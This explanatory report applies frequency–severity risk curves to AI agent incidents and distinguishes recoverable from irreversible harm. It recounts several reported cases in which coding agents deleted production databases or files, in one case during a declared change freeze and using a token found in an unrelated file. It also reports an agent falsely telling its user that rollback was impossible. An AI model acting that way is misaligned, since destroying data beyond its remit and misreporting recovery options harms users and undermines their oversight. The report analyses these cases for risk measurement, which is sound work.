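# Frequency–severity curves for AI agent incidents, and the difference between recoverable and irreversible harm

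## How a frequency–severity curve is built and read

A frequency–severity curve is a graph that shows, for every size of harm, how many events per year cause at least that much. Engineers and regulators have drawn such curves since the 1960s for nuclear reactors, railways and other activities in which small mishaps are common and disasters are rare. The same method can be applied to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or changing data, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Many of an agent's mistakes waste a few minutes of someone's time, but a few could make a company lose its customers' records. A count of mistakes gives both kinds the same weight, and an average severity may resemble neither.

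An incident here is one event in which an agent's action causes harm, even if the event involves many copies of the agent. If a single faulty instruction leads 1,000 copies to lose $100 each, that counts as one incident of $100,000, not 1,000 incidents of $100. Both ways of counting give the same yearly total but different curves, so whoever keeps the log has to choose the rule before counting.

Severity is the size of the harm from one incident, in a stated unit such as dollars, deaths or hours of outage. When the unit is deaths, the graph is called an F-N curve, where N is the number of deaths in one accident. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls the version in money an FD curve. Exposure is the amount of use over which the incidents are counted, measured in tool calls, sessions or deployment-years (one system in service for one year).

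### From a log to a curve

Suppose a firm runs a fleet of office and coding agents for ten years and logs the cost of every incident. The log has 10,000 entries: 9,000 incidents of $100, 900 of $1,000, 90 of $10,000, nine of $100,000 and one of $1 million. These figures are invented, and a real log's would be less round.

To draw the curve, the firm's analyst sorts the entries from the largest loss to the smallest and numbers them. The million-dollar incident has rank 1, and the last of the $100,000 incidents has rank 10. An entry's rank is the number of incidents at least as large as it, so tied entries all take the last rank in their group. The analyst then divides each rank by the ten years of exposure to get a yearly frequency, which is 0.1 for losses of $1 million or more and 1 for losses of $100,000 or more.

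| Loss per incident | Incidents per year | Incidents per year of at least this loss | Loss per year from incidents of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 900 | 1,000 | $90,000 |
| $1,000 | 90 | 100 | $90,000 |
| $10,000 | 9 | 10 | $90,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.9 | 1 | $90,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | $100,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | $460,000 |

The third column goes on the vertical axis and the first on the horizontal. Both axes are usually logarithmic, meaning that each equal step along them multiplies the value by ten. Ordinary axes would crowd the smaller incidents against the edge. If $1 million lay one metre to the right, $100 would lie only a tenth of a millimetre from the edge. On logarithmic axes, the five points fall on a straight line with a slope of −1, which drops one step for every step to the right.

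The last column gives the expected loss, the long-run average cost per year. It totals $460,000, but the loss in any one year may be very different. If incidents arrive independently at these average rates, about nine years in ten contain no million-dollar incident. Years without one cost $360,000 on average, and years with exactly one average $1.36 million. A firm that estimated its expected loss from a single year's log would therefore most likely get a figure about a fifth too low, but if that year included a million-dollar incident, the estimate would be nearly three times the true figure. The left end of the curve can be estimated within weeks, but the right end takes decades of operation, or pooled records from many similar fleets.

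Comparing two curves fairly also requires accounting for exposure. A fleet twice the size, used in the same way, should have about twice as many incidents of every size, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. This difference in height doesn't reflect the quality of the agents. If the invented fleet makes 10 million tool calls a year, its 1,000 incidents amount to one per 10,000 calls, a rate that can be compared with a smaller fleet's. The conversion assumes that harm grows in proportion to use. It fails for an event that affects every copy at once, because a larger fleet then has larger incidents rather than more of them.

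### What the slope changes

At slope −1, each row of the table contributes about the same amount to the yearly loss, because incidents ten times as costly happen a tenth as often. The top row contributes slightly more only because the log stops there. If the line continued to a $10 million incident once a century, the expected yearly loss would rise from $460,000 to $550,000, and another row beyond that would add another $90,000. At this slope, the expected yearly loss therefore depends on the largest loss the analyst includes.

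More generally, if the frequency of losses of at least x falls in proportion to x^(−α), each tenfold band contributes 10^(1−α) times as much as the band below it. The number α is the tail exponent, the steepness of the line without its minus sign. Three fleets with the same 1,000 incidents a year, at the same five sizes of loss, come out very differently:

| Slope | Expected loss per year | Share from $100 incidents | Share from $1 million incidents |
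|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | $110,000 | 90% | 0.01% |
| −1 | $460,000 | 20% | 22% |
| −0.5 | $13.1 million | 0.5% | 76% |

Small mistakes account for nearly all the losses on the steep line, so a manager who wants to save money should focus on reducing them. On the shallow line, eliminating every $100 incident would barely lower the total. The three fleets would look equally safe in a report that gives only the number of incidents. Shallow lines correspond to heavy tails, in which the largest losses make up much of the total, and averages from short records are then especially unreliable.

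### What the area shows, and what it hides

When the curve is redrawn on ordinary axes, the area under it equals the expected loss, which is not true on logarithmic axes. Each incident corresponds to a horizontal strip that runs from zero to the size of its loss and is as tall as its yearly frequency. The strip's area is therefore frequency times loss, and the stacked strips fill the area under the curve. For the invented fleet, the curve stands at 1,000 a year out to $100, which gives an area of $100,000. It then stands at 100 a year over the next $900, 10 over the next $9,000, 1 over the next $90,000 and 0.1 over the last $900,000. Each of these four blocks adds $90,000, so the total is again $460,000.

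A TU Delft textbook does the same calculation for deaths. In its example, a system has a 1 in 100 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that kills 100. The expected toll is 0.2 deaths per year, half from each type of accident. The textbook plots probabilities, which cannot exceed one, so a curve for a fleet with 1,000 incidents a year must plot frequencies instead. For rare events, annual probability and frequency are nearly equal.

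Very different curves can have the same area under them, and so the same expected loss. A second fleet might have 4,600 incidents a year of $100 each and never a larger one. A third might have no losses except one of $46 million about once a century. Both have an expected loss of $460,000 a year, like the first fleet. The second firm can budget for that sum, but the third might not survive its one large loss. Griesmeyer and Okrent drew this distinction for nuclear power in 1981, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*. They argued that society can usually plan for large losses that recur at a fairly constant yearly rate, while a catastrophe raises doubt about whether society can recover. This distinction is the main reason to keep the whole curve after computing the average. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, made the idea part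 of their definition of risk, a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence.

### Farmer's line and the Reactor Safety Study

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* traces the F-N curve to the nuclear industry of the 1960s and to F. R. Farmer, a British reactor-safety specialist who presented a paper on reactor siting in 1967. The horizontal axis of Farmer's graph showed how many curies of radioactive iodine-131 an accident would release, and the vertical axis showed the highest frequency he thought acceptable for it. Unlike the fleet's curve, which records past incidents, Farmer's graph set a limit, so it is an ancestor of today's criterion lines, above which a regulator treats a risk as intolerable. It also applied to single accidents, whereas the fleet's curve adds in the frequencies of all larger ones.

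Farmer's line had a slope of −1.5, as Griesmeyer and Okrent report. An accident with ten times the release had to be about 32 times as rare, so that very large accidents would contribute less to the expected harm than smaller ones. Later British papers used a slope of −1, which removes that extra strictness. Farmer measured severity by the size of the release, so a release near a city counted the same as an equal one on an empty coast. Anyone who wanted to know the deaths or property damage had to work them out for each site.

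The next large step was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). American commercial reactors of the relevant kind had run for some 200 reactor-years without one case of melted fuel, so his group had no accident records to count. Instead, it calculated how likely each chain of component failures was and added up the results. For the 100 plants it expected to be running by about 1980, the group then plotted the yearly frequency of accidents with at least a given number of deaths, beside curves for air crashes, fires, dam failures, earthquakes and hurricanes. Another graph did the same for property damage in dollars. The study estimated that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people.

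That comparison depended on the choice of unit. The curves counted only deaths soon after an accident, because there were no comparable figures for later deaths from the other hazards. The text discussed cancers that might appear decades afterwards, but the graph did not include them.

The study put the uncertainty in its early-death estimates at a factor of 4 either way for the size of an accident and a factor of 5 for its probability. Three years later, a review group commissioned by the NRC endorsed the general method but found the error bounds "greatly understated" (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The data were thin, some of the statistics were faulty, and the study had no adequate way to quantify common-cause failures, in which one shared cause disables several parts together. The group would not say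 that the probabilities themselves were too low. Some omissions tended to make them too high, chiefly the study's failure to account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident. The NRC later withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

It is debatable how much wider the margins should have been. In *WASH-1400*, a paper named after the study, Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981) proposed factors of 15 and 20 in place of 4 and 5, and said the middle estimates of early deaths might be too high. A factor of 5 either way gives a 25-fold range for the probability, while a factor of 20 gives a 400-fold range. On a logarithmic graph, the second band is nearly twice as tall as the first, so this large increase looks modest.

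Not every curve depends on a model. For British transport, HSE_PLACEHOLDER 

*[Correction: the unfinished sentence just above, with its placeholder, is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The paragraph reads as follows.]*

Some curves are drawn from accident records instead of a model. *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, commissioned by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, bases its curves for rail, road and air on fatal accidents between 1967 and 2001. Such records support the left and middle of a curve well. At the far right, where events are expected less than once in the period recorded, analysts still have to rely on a model, as Rasmussen did.

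### Why a risk matrix keeps less

Many organisations use a simpler tool, the risk matrix, which is a table with a few grades of likelihood along one side and a few grades of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as "low", "medium" or "high". Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, makes the general point that a qualitative assessment produces adjectives, while a quantitative one produces a probability distribution of outcomes.

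Grading frequency and severity with adjectives loses a good deal of information. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. Very different risks can share a cell. If the top severity grade is "$100,000 or more", the first fleet's $100,000 incidents sit in the same row as the third fleet's $46 million loss, which is 460 times as large.

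Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than chance when the severe hazards are the rare ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his example, which uses a matrix with two grades on each axis. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with the cut at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.65 and frequency 0.10 falls in a "medium" cell, and the product of its severity and frequency is 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales is "low", yet its product is 0.14. Every "medium" hazard on this line has a smaller product than every "low" one.

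It is less clear how often matrices rank risks in the wrong order in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry, where the more severe infections were rarer. The matrix correctly ranked the real "medium" risks above the real "low" ones, and the order reversed only after they added invented data points. They advise against abandoning matrices entirely. But their single "low" category covered a 1,000-fold range of risk, and they cite an international standard's warning that matrix ratings cannot be added together, so no number of "low" risks makes a "medium" one. This is a serious gap for agents, because the question is often how many small failures weigh as much as one large one. The frequency–severity curve gives at least one answer, by comparing their expected losses.

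### Recoverable and irreversible harm

Neither tool has an axis for whether the harm is recoverable. TU Delft notes that the area of flooded wetland is easy to measure but may misstate the damage, because a wetland can recover quickly or slowly. Some scales include irreversibility in their severity grades. The British health-service scale that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted lists irreversible health effects under its highest grade, together with deaths and harm to many patients.

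For agent incidents, it is better to treat the two properties separately. Harm is recoverable if the affected people have the means to restore what the incident changed, even if doing so takes time and money. Harm is irreversible if no available means can restore some part of what changed, even if somebody pays compensation. Both definitions cover the affected state, such as a database, a secret or a person's health, but not the time spent on repair. Lost time can't be recovered, so including it would make every harm irreversible.

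| | Small severity | Large severity |
|---|---|---|
| **Recoverable** | An agent deletes a draft, and its owner restores it from the bin. | An agent takes a payment service down for a day, and engineers restore the service and all its data. |
| **Irreversible** | An agent mentions one employee's salary to a colleague, who cannot unlearn it. | An agent restarts a machine during maintenance and kills a worker. |

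An outage can be fully repaired even if it costs millions, but a leaked salary stays known even if the leak costs almost nothing. A leaked password is recoverable if its owner replaces it before anyone uses it. A deletion is recoverable from a backup only if the people who need the backup can reach it.

An analyst can separate recoverable from irreversible harm on a frequency–severity curve by drawing a line for each. The two frequencies add up to the original curve at every severity. Suppose that nine of the invented fleet's 90 yearly incidents of $1,000 are leaks of private facts, which can't be undone, and that the firm fully repairs everything else, including the million-dollar incident. The irreversible line is flat at nine a year and stops at $1,000, while the recoverable line extends to $1 million. A manager who looked only at the right-hand end of the combined curve would spend the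 whole safety budget on harm that the firm can already repair.

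## Deletions by coding agents: the same mistake with and without recovery

A deletion can belong on either the recoverable or the irreversible line, and nobody may know which on the day it happens. Between July 2025 and November 2026, news outlets reported five incidents in which an AI agent deleted, or allegedly deleted, data that its user wanted to keep. The owner recovered the data in four of them. In the fifth, a Swedish production company permanently lost a finished television season, but the broadcaster denies that AI was to blame.

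### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On the afternoon of 24 April 2026, the agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, which is used for testing. A login credential there didn't match, and the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

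To do this, the agent needed an API token, a password that programs use, which it found in an unrelated file. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it also permitted deletions. The agent sent a single command, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, which customers were using. The command deleted the database within nine seconds and, as far as Crane could tell, also deleted the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

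Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. PocketOS restored its newest usable backup, which was three months old. Its customers could work again, but without any reservations or sign-ups made since then. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, and expected reconciling the payments to take weeks.

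On 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had just told him the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* described the recovery as "apparently in full". Railway soon published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data". Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" even for customers who never set up backups themselves. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's command had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

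### Reconciling the reports

The deletion happened on 24 April. Crane's post refers to it as "yesterday afternoon" and to the current day as Saturday, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reproduces the post with the date 25 April. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* also dates the deletion to 24 April.

Crane doesn't say exactly when the complete outage ended, but his customers were working again from the old backup by the time he published. Three months of records remained missing for about three days. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported "a 30-hour outage", but 30 hours was how long Crane had waited for an answer about recovery.

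Early stories reported that months of data had been lost, while later ones reported a full recovery. The later ones are more likely to be right, because Crane had fiercely criticized Railway two days earlier and had good reason to object if records were still missing. But his post passed on a message from Railway's chief executive, and the words "all their data" are Railway's. PocketOS also had to combine the recovered database with whatever its customers had entered into the old copy over the weekend, and neither company has described how that went. On this evidence, the harm was recoverable, though a good deal of working time and perhaps a few records were lost.

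### A deletion that the same host would not undo

Soon afterwards another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, lost data and asked for the same help in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The customer kept the bookings and financial records of a children's science-education franchise on Railway. A command run inside the database had erased a whole group of tables. Nothing in the thread suggests that an agent ran it.

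According to the reply marked as the solution on Railway's forum, the two cases differ because PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume through Railway's own interface, and Railway has safeguards for such deletions. Here the volume was intact, and the database had executed a valid command. Railway could not undo the command because the customer had set up no backups. When the thread closed, the customer had saved a copy of the database files and was trying to rebuild the records from the database's log of changes.

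Of the two deletions, Railway could undo only PocketOS's, even though its command looks worse because it removed the whole disk. Abdelwahab's post suggests that Railway also had an off-site copy for the second customer, and the forum reply doesn't explain why that copy would not have contained the tables. If it did, the customer lacked access to the copy.

### DataTalks.Club: a copy the owner could not see

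Access also determined how long recovery took at DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the founder, Grigorev (2026), describes letting Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code operate Terraform. Terraform builds and removes cloud infrastructure, and lists what it has built in a "state file". Grigorev had left that file on his old laptop, so Terraform began building everything a second time. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

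Meanwhile he copied over an archive from the old laptop. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the new state file with one that listed the live course platform. At about 11 p.m. on 26 February 2026, the agent ran the command that destroys everything listed in the state file. Grigorev saw the command and let it run because he still thought the file listed only duplicates. The command removed the platform and a database with two and a half years of homework and projects. The small setup mistake on the new laptop, to which Fortune (2026) attributes the loss, only produced the duplicates. The live database was in danger only after the agent restored the old state file.

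In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he didn't panic at first because Amazon Web Services (AWS) backed up the database every night at 2 a.m. Then he found that AWS had deleted the backups along with the database. His support plan didn't let him report a technical fault, so he upgraded it, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS staff soon found a snapshot, a stored copy of the database, that he couldn't see in his account. They finished restoring the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone, at about 10 p.m. the next day.

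By his account, everything was back to normal. If AWS restored the 2 a.m. backup, students' work from the 21 hours before the deletion would be missing, but he doesn't report such a gap. He is the only source for the story, though he had little to gain from a version in which he blames himself. Despite the reported recovery, Tom's Hardware wrote in a headline that 2.5 years of records "were nuked in an instant".

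### Replit: a false report that nothing could be done

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online programming platform. Although he had declared a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 executive records and about as many company profiles, according to SaaStr. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, Fortune (2025) reported.

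Lemkin then asked about a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state. The agent wrongly replied that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases. In a post quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reverses database changes.

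SaaStr says the agent "lied", in quotation marks, but also reports that it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks. That is enough to explain a wrong answer without any intent to deceive. Fortune credits Lemkin with rescuing the data, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. They can both be right, since Lemkin used a feature that Replit had built.

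If Lemkin had believed the agent's answer and started again from an empty database, he might never have tried the rollback, and a recoverable loss could have become permanent. He did try it within about a day of his first post on the deletion. A rollback discards every change made since the saved state, but Lemkin didn't report losing anything that way.

### The lecture notes and the television season

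In the autumn of 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message saying that the agent had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of notes from 2023 and had not restored them. The message included a question about whether he could restore them from Dropbox, where he stored his files. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that he recovered everything from Dropbox's version history. This account is based on Baude's own post and screenshot. Unlike Replit's agent, this one generated an accurate report of the damage and pointed to the right remedy.

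The television case is the only one of the five with a permanent loss, and it has the weakest evidence that an agent was involved. The Swedish channel TV4 had planned to start a new season of the competition show *The Challenge Sverige* on 22 November 2026. In October the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes the newspaper's estimate that "several hundred days of work" were gone.

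TV4's account changed as the story spread. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that the channel first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation blamed "the human factor" and not AI. "The human factor" could include a person giving an agent too much access, but TV4 also flatly denied that AI was to blame. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. A register should therefore record the loss as confirmed and the agent's role as disputed.

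The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. The harm is irreversible because a new edit replaces the old one but doesn't restore it. It is still limited to roughly the cost of the second edit and the delay. If the footage had also been lost, editors couldn't have remade the season.

| Case | Action | Lost at first | Surviving copy | Who could restore it | Time to recovery | Residual loss |
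|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Agent deleted a disk at the host | Live database and the backups on the same disk | Host's own copy | Railway | About three days | None, according to Railway |
| Replit and SaaStr | Agent deleted live records during a freeze | About 2,400 records | Earlier saved state | Lemkin, with Replit's rollback | About a day or less | None known |
| DataTalks.Club | Agent destroyed the live platform | 2.5 years of coursework | Snapshot hidden from the owner | AWS | About 23 hours | None known; at worst about 21 hours of coursework |
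| *The Challenge Sverige* | Disputed | Finished edit of a season | Raw footage only | Nobody | None; new edit due in 2027 | The whole edit |
| Lecture notes | Agent deleted files during a page check | Syllabus and a set of notes | Dropbox version history | Baude | Unknown, probably short | None known |

One of these five deletions was permanent, but the share among all deletions by agents could be higher or lower. The five cases became known because someone posted about them or tipped off a newspaper. People rarely publicise a file they restored from the bin, and a firm that has lost everything may prefer to keep quiet. There is also no count of the sessions in which agents deleted nothing of value. The cases can show how recovery succeeds or fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often such deletions happen.

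### Why one command can have very different severities

A backup helps only if the same deletion can't remove it. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the deletion also removed the backups that the owners checked first, because the same system managed both the backups and the data. Both recovered data from copies that customers could neither see nor delete. An agent with a customer's password has the same access as the customer, so it can't delete those copies either.

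The drawback is that the customer can't restore such a copy either. Baude could recover his files himself. Grigorev had to buy a support plan and wait most of a day, although AWS had found the snapshot within two hours of the deletion. Crane waited about three days. Both companies spent most of the recovery time waiting for someone else to act.

Grigorev has since tried to get both advantages. He exports backups to separate storage that he controls, and every night a program builds a fresh database from the latest automatic backup and runs a simple query on it. This test should reveal a faulty backup the next morning rather than during an emergency, and a similar test might have warned Mastiff.

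Copies also expire, so it matters how quickly somebody notices the loss. Before the PocketOS incident, a customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but the same request from a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to programs. Crane noticed within minutes, so with that window he could have cancelled the deletion and avoided the whole weekend's disruption. The window wouldn't help a firm whose agent deletes a database at 5 p.m. on Friday if nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. People usually notice a dead website sooner than that, but old lecture notes could be missing for months before anyone notices. An agent's accurate report of its own mistake is useful partly because it can shorten this delay.

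A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose a firm has 1,000 days of records and adds 1,000 records a day. Each hour of downtime costs it $1,000, and each lost record costs $5 to reconstruct. An agent deletes the database at midday. The rows differ only in the firm's means of recovery.

| Means of recovery | Downtime | Records lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
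| The firm can undo the deletion itself | 15 minutes | 0 | $250 |
| Separate backup from the previous midnight | 2 hours | 500 | $4,500 |
| The same backup, but only the host can restore it | 24 hours | 500 | $26,500 |
| Separate backup, three months old | 2 hours | 90,000 | $452,000 |
| No copy | 24 hours | 1,000,000 | $5,024,000 |

The cost in the last row is about 20,000 times the cost in the first, and it assumes that the firm can reconstruct its records. Suppose agents deleted the databases of 1,000 such firms, of which 999 had a separate backup from the previous midnight and one had no copy. The deletions would cost the 999 firms about $4.5 million in total and the other firm $5 million. A log that records every case as "agent deleted database" gives the frequency of the mistake but almost no information about its severity. The analyst also needs to know how many of the systems the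 agent can reach have no usable copy. The next section discusses rating agents' actions by how reversible they are, which has the same difficulty.

### Revising the first day's severity

A register of these incidents should record both recovery time, which is how long the owner goes without the full data, and residual loss, which is what is still missing after all restoration attempts have ended. It should keep the two separate because converting hours of waiting into lost records requires assumptions like those in the table above. It should also note when partial service resumed. For PocketOS, this would separate the stoppage from the longer period in which customers worked with old data.

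Early estimates of residual loss can be very wrong. At DataTalks.Club, the estimate changed twice in about two hours. Grigorev first expected to lose less than a day of coursework, because he trusted the nightly backup. When he couldn't find the backup, the likely loss rose to two and a half years, or about 21,900 hours. Then AWS found its snapshot, and the estimate fell to at most 21 hours. An incident record written at midnight would have overstated the residual loss by a factor of about 1,000, while one written as soon as the website went down could have been right by luck.

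If nothing is missing in the end, the factor is infinite. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the incident drops off the curve for residual loss and stays only on the curve for recovery time. An analyst who never makes the correction draws the irreversible line too high, possibly at its far right end, where a single incident matters most.

This has already happened to PocketOS. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* is an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, with a summary labelled "AI generated". On 20 November 2026, almost seven months after Railway recovered the data, the entry still described the deletion of all backups, "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage, and didn't mention the recovery. Anyone who takes severities from it will count the recovered database as lost and a wait for information as a 30-hour outage.

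A register could avoid this if its editors recorded the first severity as a dated estimate with a range. On 25 April, the editors would have put PocketOS's residual loss at between zero and three months of records, citing Crane. On 27 April they would have added "none known", again citing Crane, and later Railway's confirmation. They would keep the older figures visible so readers could see how far off first estimates tend to be.

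The editors would also need to recheck each incident at fixed times, for example after a week, after a month, and when the host's copies are due to expire. Data that hasn't been recovered by then is probably gone. Editors who wait for news may miss corrections, because the press is more likely to report that a database was deleted than that it was restored. Fixed times also make years comparable. If an analyst compares last year's incidents, after a year of corrections, with this month's first-day figures, the new agents will seem more destructive than the old ones even if they aren't.

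## How often agent actions cannot be undone

To estimate what share of agent actions would be permanent if they turned out to be mistakes, an analyst needs a sample of ordinary use rather than five publicised deletions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published an estimate of that share in February 2026.

### A sample of a million tool calls

A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the company's public API, through which other firms run Claude inside their own products. Claude rated each call using the instructions and conversation that came before it. It judged 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, irreversible; Anthropic gives the example of emailing a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared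 to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

In a sample this large, sampling error could shift the 0.8% estimate by only about 0.02 percentage points. Errors in Claude's ratings could shift it much more. Anthropic checked the ratings against internal data where it could, but its privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the sampled calls. Because nearly all calls are reversible, misjudging even a small fraction of them can distort the result. If Claude wrongly marked 1 in 200 reversible calls as irreversible and missed no irreversible ones, the true share would be 0.3%. If it marked every reversible call correctly but missed half of the irreversible ones, the true share would be 1.6%.

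When rating human involvement, Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none, for example when an agent was only analysing a message that a human had written. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, and the share among irreversible calls could be different again.

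Claude judged each call separately because Anthropic has no reliable way to link API calls into sessions. Anthropic also could not tell whether an action had real effects. Some of the financial trades may have been simulated, and the company believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests. The sample represents calls rather than customers, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times an hour has far more weight than one that sends three invoices a day. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and a firm whose agents mostly write to customers or move money could have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

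### From a share of calls to a yearly frequency

A share becomes a frequency when it is multiplied by the amount of use and by the rate of error:

errors per year = calls per day × irreversible share × error rate among irreversible calls × 365

Suppose agents worldwide make a billion tool calls a day. At a rate of 0.8%, 8 million of those calls would be irreversible. Nearly all of these should be harmless, because an email that can't be recalled does no damage if the customer was meant to receive it. But if agents make a mistake in 1 of every 100,000 irreversible actions, that would be 80 irreversible mistakes a day, or 29,200 a year.

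| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per day | 1 billion | Assumed |
| Irreversible share | 0.8% | Claude's ratings of Anthropic's sample |
| Errors among irreversible calls | 1 in 100,000 | Assumed |
| Mistaken irreversible actions per day | 80 | Product of the three |

Only the irreversible share comes from data. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would give 8,000 a day, and a rate of 1 in 10 million would give less than one. Anthropic's figures are compatible with both rates. The rating errors described above could change the result about fivefold between the lowest and highest shares, but the two error rates differ by a factor of 10,000. A better estimate of the error rate would therefore improve the calculation far more than a larger sample of calls.

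Human review would reduce the 80 by less than one might expect, to about 51 if people checked 73% of the irreversible actions and stopped half of the mistakes they saw.

A single firm's hypothetical fleet, with 10 million tool calls a year, would make 80,000 irreversible calls and, at the assumed error rate, an average of 0.8 mistakes a year among them. If the mistakes are independent, the fleet has a 55% chance of at least one in any given year, so its owner could learn very little from a first year without one.

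The 80 daily mistakes may also amount to fewer than 80 incidents, because mistakes that many copies make from a single cause count as one incident. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, covered in a later section, was an incident of this kind.

Placing the result on a frequency–severity curve also requires the share of incidents that cause at least a given loss. If each of the 29,200 yearly mistakes were a separate incident and 1 in 10,000 of them cost $1 million or more, the curve for irreversible harm would show about three incidents a year at that level. Anthropic's study has no such loss figures. Claude scored each call's risk from 1 to 10, but Anthropic recommends using these scores to compare actions, not as absolute measurements.

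### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

Suppose a firm asks an agent to reduce its storage bill. The agent shortens the firm's backup retention period from 30 days to one, which anyone in the firm could change back. It then deletes a database it thinks is unused. The firm could restore the database from that morning's backup, but nobody notices the deletion, and the next day the storage system discards the backup under the new setting. Both actions were reversible when the agent took them, and the loss became permanent later without the agent doing anything else. Someone who rated each action separately would therefore have counted neither as irreversible.

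Information can leak in a similar way. An agent reads a confidential file, which changes nothing, and then requests a web page whose address includes a line from the file. Both calls look like reading, but the second gives the line to the owner of the web page.

Rating calls one at a time can also overstate how often harm is permanent. PocketOS's deletion looked permanent from the command alone, but the host had kept a copy. The true share of agents' work that has permanent effects could therefore be higher or lower than 0.8%.

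The share of calls that are irreversible also can't be read as a share of tasks. If each task took 50 calls and irreversible calls were spread evenly and independently, 33% of tasks would contain at least one. The figure would be lower if these calls cluster in a few kinds of work, which seems likely because an agent that sends one email often sends many.

### Five classes instead of two

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five "Reversibility Classes" instead of just reversible and irreversible. The paper is a November 2026 preprint from Two Much Labs in Singapore.

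| Class | What recovery requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Reading a file |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration by whoever is using the agent | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to a state that the user accepts | Placing an order that the shop will cancel for a fee |
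| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Deleting a disk that only the hosting company can restore |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation is possible | Sending a confidential file to a stranger |

R1 requires that the earlier state is completely recorded, that the user can already restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. For example, a log may show a product's old price, but the user may not have permission to change the price back, or a customer may already have bought at the wrong price.

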